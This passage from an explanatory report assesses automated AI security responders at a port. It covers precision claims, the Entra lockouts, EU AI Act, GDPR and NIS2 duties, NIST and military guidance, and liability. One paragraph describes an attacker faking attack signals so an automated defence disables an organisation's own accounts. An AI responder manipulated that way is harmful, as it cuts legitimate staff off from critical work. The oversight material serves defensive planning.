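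Defender's predictive shielding is even harder to assess this way. Microsoft designed it to tighten security on the accounts and machines that an attacker may reach next. Some will not yet be compromised. A count of correct detections doesn't measure how much legitimate work these restrictions interrupt.

Accuracy can also vary widely between customers, which an average doesn't show. If Defender took 10,000 actions across many organisations and 99 percent were right, 100 would be wrong. Those errors might be spread evenly, or most might fall on a few organisations with unusual systems. A port that runs large migrations at night could be one of those few, so it has reason to find out how the errors are distributed.

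An attacker could also trigger an automated response deliberately. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, describes how an attacker could produce strong enough signs of an attack to make an automated system disable an organisation's own access. The paper does not report a field incident, but the attack it describes shows a weakness in precision as a measure. If an intruder misuses the duty manager's account so that the system disables it, the detection is correct, but the intruder still gets what they wanted.

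Darktrace says its product "autonomously responded to" 58 percent of incidents at a US municipality, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the responses were right. *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a consultant who says leaders should accept that perhaps one or two percent of automatic actions will need reversing. That is similar to Microsoft's figure, but it is a planning assumption rather than a measurement.

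The most useful comparison comes from a company that used security products from several suppliers. Fenigshtein, writing for Microsoft, says that Defender stopped an attack on the domain controllers it protected, while the attackers encrypted others that used a different product. This is better evidence than most case studies because both sets of machines faced the same attackers. But Microsoft selected the case, the machines may have differed in other ways, and the case provides no evidence about false containment. None of the speed or precision figures in this section comes from an independent test.

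### The Entra lockouts

In April 2025, Entra ID, Microsoft's service for checking logins, wrongly warned administrators at many organisations that users' credentials had leaked. The alerts led to automatic lockouts, according to Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025). Administrators were suspicious of the warnings because the users had not used these credentials anywhere else.

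Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* quotes Microsoft as saying that on 18 April it found it had been storing some users' short-lived refresh tokens in its internal logs. A refresh token keeps someone signed in without asking for a password again. Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens to protect those users, which unintentionally generated the alerts. Microsoft said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to the tokens.

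Microsoft's statement confirms that the alerts were mistaken, but the claim that they caused the lockouts comes from Field Effect. Reports also blame MACE Credential Revocation, a new Microsoft application that appeared in customers' systems just before the alerts. In *Office 365 for IT Pros' An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation (2025)*, an affected customer says the application arrived in their system at 05:00:42 on Saturday 19 April.

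Microsoft's date for the alerts looks a day late. Microsoft placed them between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, but Field Effect says they began on the evening of 18 April. An evening in North America is early the next morning in UTC, so Field Effect's date fits the customer's account of Saturday 19 April.

These reports show how one supplier's mistake can cause false containment at many organisations at once, though nothing in them suggests that an AI agent chose the lockouts. The customer found no mention of an Entra problem on Microsoft's service health dashboard, so administrators had to work out for themselves whether to trust the alerts.

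The limits in the port's sample grant would not have stopped a lockout inside Entra, because such a lockout doesn't pass through the port's policy gate. The port therefore needs a list of the automatic responses in every product it owns, including any that a supplier can switch on remotely.

Nokia's *Stopping DDoS is easy* describes a similar problem in a Microsoft 365 outage. The defence against a flood of malicious traffic also blocked a significant share of customers' legitimate traffic and caused more trouble than the attack. Nokia sells protection against such floods and gives the account second-hand.

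In July 2024, a defective CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The outage shows that harm from a faulty security tool can spread widely. It is not evidence about how well automatic systems choose responses, because the crashes did not result from an automated decision to contain a threat.

### What the public record leaves out

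First-hand accounts from 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent locking out the wrong user or isolating the wrong machine on a live network are very hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Customers noticed the Entra lockouts partly because so many of them had the same problem on the same weekend. If an agent isolated a single server at a seaport by mistake, the port would have little reason to publicize it, and the supplier would have even less.

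When a device is released from isolation automatically, even the organisation affected may not notice that isolating it was a mistake. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Defender's isolation ends after a set time. This limits the harm from a wrongful isolation, but an employee whose laptop starts working again after lunch may never report the problem. A supplier that counted only the actions that staff reversed or complained about would miss it.

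Successes are hard to count too. When a system isolates a machine early, nobody can observe what the intruder would have done next. Some contained attacks would have failed anyway, so a supplier that counts every containment as a prevented breach exaggerates its product's value. A public record that lists only outages understates that value, because it omits the attacks the system stopped, including some that would have become disasters.

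Even honest figures from different suppliers would be difficult to compare because the suppliers count different things. Suppose one product takes 1,000 actions a year at a port, 10 of them wrong, and another takes 100, 5 of them wrong. The first has higher precision, 99 percent against 95, but interrupts legitimate work twice as often. It may still be the better choice if it stops many more attacks, which neither percentage measures.

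To compare the products properly, the port would need to know how many attacks each one faced and missed, how many machines and accounts it protected, and how many hours of work were lost to each wrongful action. The port can collect the figures on lost hours itself. For every automatic action, staff could record whether the target was legitimate, when its users lost service and when they could work again, even if the product had already released the target.

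## What do law and official guidance require?

If the port's agent isolates server A by mistake and the cranes stop, the port may have to report it to a regulator, even though there was no attack. That duty comes from EU cybersecurity law, which has no separate rules for AI responders. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act probably don't apply to an agent that only defends a network. Neither law forbids automatic isolation. Most of the detailed instructions for doing it safely are in official guidance, which private companies do not have to follow.

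### Is the agent a high-risk system?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that serve as safety components in certain critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act's Annex III covers road traffic, utilities that supply electricity, gas, heating or water, and digital infrastructure that is critical. Ports are not on the list.

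An agent like the port's would probably fall outside this category even at a water company. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 limit the category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, according to Cuatrecasas, another law firm. They exclude systems that only inform people, optimise operations or provide cybersecurity. The Act's preamble also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and gives water-pressure monitors as an example of a safety component.

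An agent that chooses responses to cyber incidents could arguably still be a safety component under the Act. The definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and an agent that wrongly isolated a pumping station's controller could do that. This argument would probably fail because the preamble deals with cybersecurity so directly, but a preamble only helps to interpret a law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) aren't binding either, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

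The word "solely" also limits the exclusion. If the port's agent could stop a crane to prevent a collision, it would also be doing safety work. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* warns that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, so the port would have to check the rules for its cranes. Annex III has a separate employment category that includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so the port should not use its agent's login records to rate its staff.

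The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A navy that uses the agent only to defend its warships is therefore exempt, but a civilian port that buys the same product is covered, even if naval vessels sometimes berth there.

The EU has postponed its high-risk AI rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

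### What human oversight would involve

Article 14 of the Act sets the standard for human oversight of high-risk systems. The port could adopt it voluntarily. A supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
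- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. An agent that isolated server A on its own could meet the standard, provided someone could notice and reverse the action in time. The required oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used, so a supplier would have to justify supervising server A and a laptop differently.

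The "safe state" is harder to define for a responder than for most machines. Halting the agent would leave server A isolated, so the port would need to specify whether a halt should also reconnect it. Reconnecting it automatically would be dangerous if the attack were real.

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. People can ask for an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but this right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, so it would not help a shipping company whose containers were late.

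### Suspending a person's account

Disabling an account affects the person who uses it, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

If the agent disables a crane planner's account after a suspicious login and no person takes part, the decision is solely automated. Whether its effect is significant depends on what the planner loses. A week without access to the system that assigns shifts, and therefore without pay, would probably be significant, but an hour without email while an analyst checks the login probably would not.

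A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the human step is only a token one. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud, finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who approves every suspension without reviewing it may add no legal protection.

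Article 22 of the GDPR permits significant automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis for an employer, because staff can rarely refuse freely. The GDPR's preamble mentions the security and reliability of a service as one purpose for which a law might authorise such decisions. But a general duty to handle incidents does not clearly authorise automatic suspensions of people, so the port shouldn't assume it has that authority.

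The safest course is to give every affected employee access to a person who will review the decision, listen to the employee and reverse the decision if it was wrong. Article 22 requires this protection when a decision rests on a contract or consent. The sample grant already has an analyst review each suspension within an hour. The port should add a telephone number for complaints, since an employee can't email the SOC from a disabled account. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so the port's lawyers should check the current text before relying on any of its exceptions.

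### Reporting attacks and mistakes under NIS2

The most important binding rules for the port come from NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in many sectors, including port operators. Each EU country implements the directive through its own law, so the details differ.

NIS2 requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They must cover incident handling, backups, disaster recovery and other plans to keep the organisation working. In judging what is proportionate, the port must consider how likely incidents are and how much economic and social harm they could do. This gives the port a legal reason to estimate mission impact, but NIS2 doesn't prescribe a method or specify which responses may run automatically.

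The port must report any significant incident, which includes one that has caused or could cause severe disruption to its services. If it learns of ransomware on server A at 02:26 on 8 December 2026, the deadlines are:

| Report | Latest time | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 02:26 on 9 December | Whether the port suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected |
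| Incident notification | 02:26 on 11 December | A first assessment of severity and impact |
| Final report | One month after the notification | The likely cause, the impact and the measures taken |

If the attack also exposed personal data in customs files, the port might have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR.

These deadlines run from when the port becomes aware of the incident, which may be unclear when an agent responds before staff do. If the agent isolates server A at 02:26 and nobody reads the alert until 07:00, a regulator could ask why staff learned of the incident hours after the port's own system had responded to it. A cautious port would therefore count the deadlines from 02:26.

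NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The definition doesn't require an attacker. If a port's AI agent mistakes a data migration for ransomware and stops unloading for a day, the port may have to report the shutdown. A ten-minute interruption with no ship at the quay would hardly be severe enough to report. Regulators could learn a good deal about automatic responses from such reports, if organisations recognise that they have to file them.

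The port's board must approve the security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and national law must allow board members to be held liable for violations. For large port operators, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A board that lets its security team switch on automatic isolation without first discussing it takes a legal risk as well as an operational one.

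### What NIST advises

NIST guidance is voluntary for private US companies unless a contract or regulator makes it binding. A Coast Guard rule that took effect in July 2025 requires US ports to have a cybersecurity officer and a response plan, and to report incidents.

NIST (2025) released Revision 3 of SP 800-61, the incident response guide by Nelson and colleagues, on 3 April 2025. The previous revision gave criteria for choosing a containment strategy, much like those in CISA's playbooks. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61* lists these criteria, and the closest to mission impact is service availability.

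Revision 3 focuses on managing risk across the whole organisation because the details of incident response change too quickly for one fixed document. It follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose examples of containment include both automatic action by security software and steps that responders choose themselves. NIST therefore accepts automatic containment but gives no threshold for using it, so the port has to set its own. Revision 3 does recommend that an organisation's policy name who may disconnect equipment.

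NIST is also writing guidance specifically on AI and cybersecurity. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft in December 2025. They see AI as a way to sort incidents and recommend containment steps faster, and they make several suggestions that would fit the port's agent:

- Compare the AI's estimate of an incident's scope with reliable data, and have a person review it.
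- Share its findings with their context and confidence scores.
- Preserve its logs, inputs, outputs and chain of decisions.
- Be ready to remove a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges quickly.
- Decide in advance when to roll back an AI component.
- Decide which incident notifications can go out automatically and which need human review, especially if they have legal consequences.

The last suggestion would be useful for NIS2 reports. An agent could draft the early warning at 02:30, but a person should check it before the port tells a regulator that it suspects a crime.

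The draft is less clear about approval. Megas and colleagues recommend human review and validation of the response when AI is used for defence, but automated blocking and isolation to resist AI-enabled attacks. These are compatible if a person reviews the isolation afterwards, but the draft doesn't specify which actions should wait for approval. It also lists mission assurance as a use of AI, with examples such as deciding which systems to restore first, but doesn't recommend that organisations estimate how a containment step would affect their work.

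According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency is still reviewing comments on the draft and has renamed it, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence". The profile is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may use it as a benchmark for diligence, in which case a port that ignored it could have to explain why.

### Military networks

The US Defense Department's best-known rules on autonomy don't cover network defence. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. But the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon. Both exclusions apply to an agent that isolates servers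 on a naval base.

This exclusion may change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported in June that the department had 90 days to rewrite the directive. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. Anyone relying on the exclusion needs to check whether a newer version keeps it.

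A military agent outside the directive is still subject to rules. The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020 and repeated in the directive, make personnel responsible for how they use AI and call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for national-security AI that is controllable and preserves clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). These aims are broad, so a commander would still need a grant of authority to know whether the agent may disconnect a particular server.

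The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, also issued an instruction in July on testing "cyberspace effects and enabling capabilities", including cyber weapons. This wording fits attacking an enemy's network better than isolating one's own server, although "enabling capabilities" could be read broadly enough to include both.

### Advice for physical equipment and AI agents

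Operational technology means systems that run physical equipment, such as the controllers in the port's cranes. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document is only advisory, but it is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions for such equipment.

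The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and to take part in decisions that could affect it. They also recommend that an AI system fail without disrupting critical operations, that operators be able to bypass it, and that staff keep the skills to work without it. They warn that when nobody can explain an AI system's output, engineers have more trouble finding the cause of an error.

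This advice also applies to isolating Server A, because the cranes depend on it even though it is an ordinary office computer. A safe fallback would let each crane finish its current lift and then work from a printed schedule. Cutting off a crane's own controller is much more dangerous, because the crane may be holding a container over people. The agent shouldn't decide whether cutting it off is safe. The port could have a conventional safety controller lower the load first, with a crane operator in charge.

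For AI agents in general, the Australian Centre's 2026 guidance, described earlier, leaves it to designers and operators to decide which actions need approval.

### Who answers for a wrongful isolation

Nobody can fine or sue the agent, so people and companies are responsible for what it does. The head of the SOC may be accountable to the port's managers, but the port itself will usually be accountable to outside parties.

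| What happened | Who would normally answer |
|---|---|
| The port had no adequate way to handle or recover from incidents | The port, and possibly its board members, to the national NIS2 regulator |
| A suspension broke the GDPR | The port, to the employee and the data-protection authority |
| A ship missed its departure | The port, to the shipping line, if their contract or national law makes it liable |
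| Defective software isolated server A | The supplier, to the port, as far as their contract and national law allow |
| Defective software led to a worker's injury | The software's manufacturer, and perhaps the port as employer |

If an outside security company suspends accounts on the port's behalf, the port is normally still responsible for those decisions under the GDPR. The company may also be liable if it ignored the port's instructions or its own legal duties.

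The last row of the table will soon become more important with a new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they can't claim for property used only for business, so the port couldn't claim for idle cranes. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025, so a company's claim for such losses still depends on its contract and on national law.

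The port's ability to recover its losses may depend on contract terms it accepted years before the incident. Before switching on automatic isolation, the port should check whether the supplier limits its liability to the subscription price and whether the supplier must hand over the records showing why the agent acted. Kang and colleagues' responsibility score could help organise those records, but no court has to follow it.
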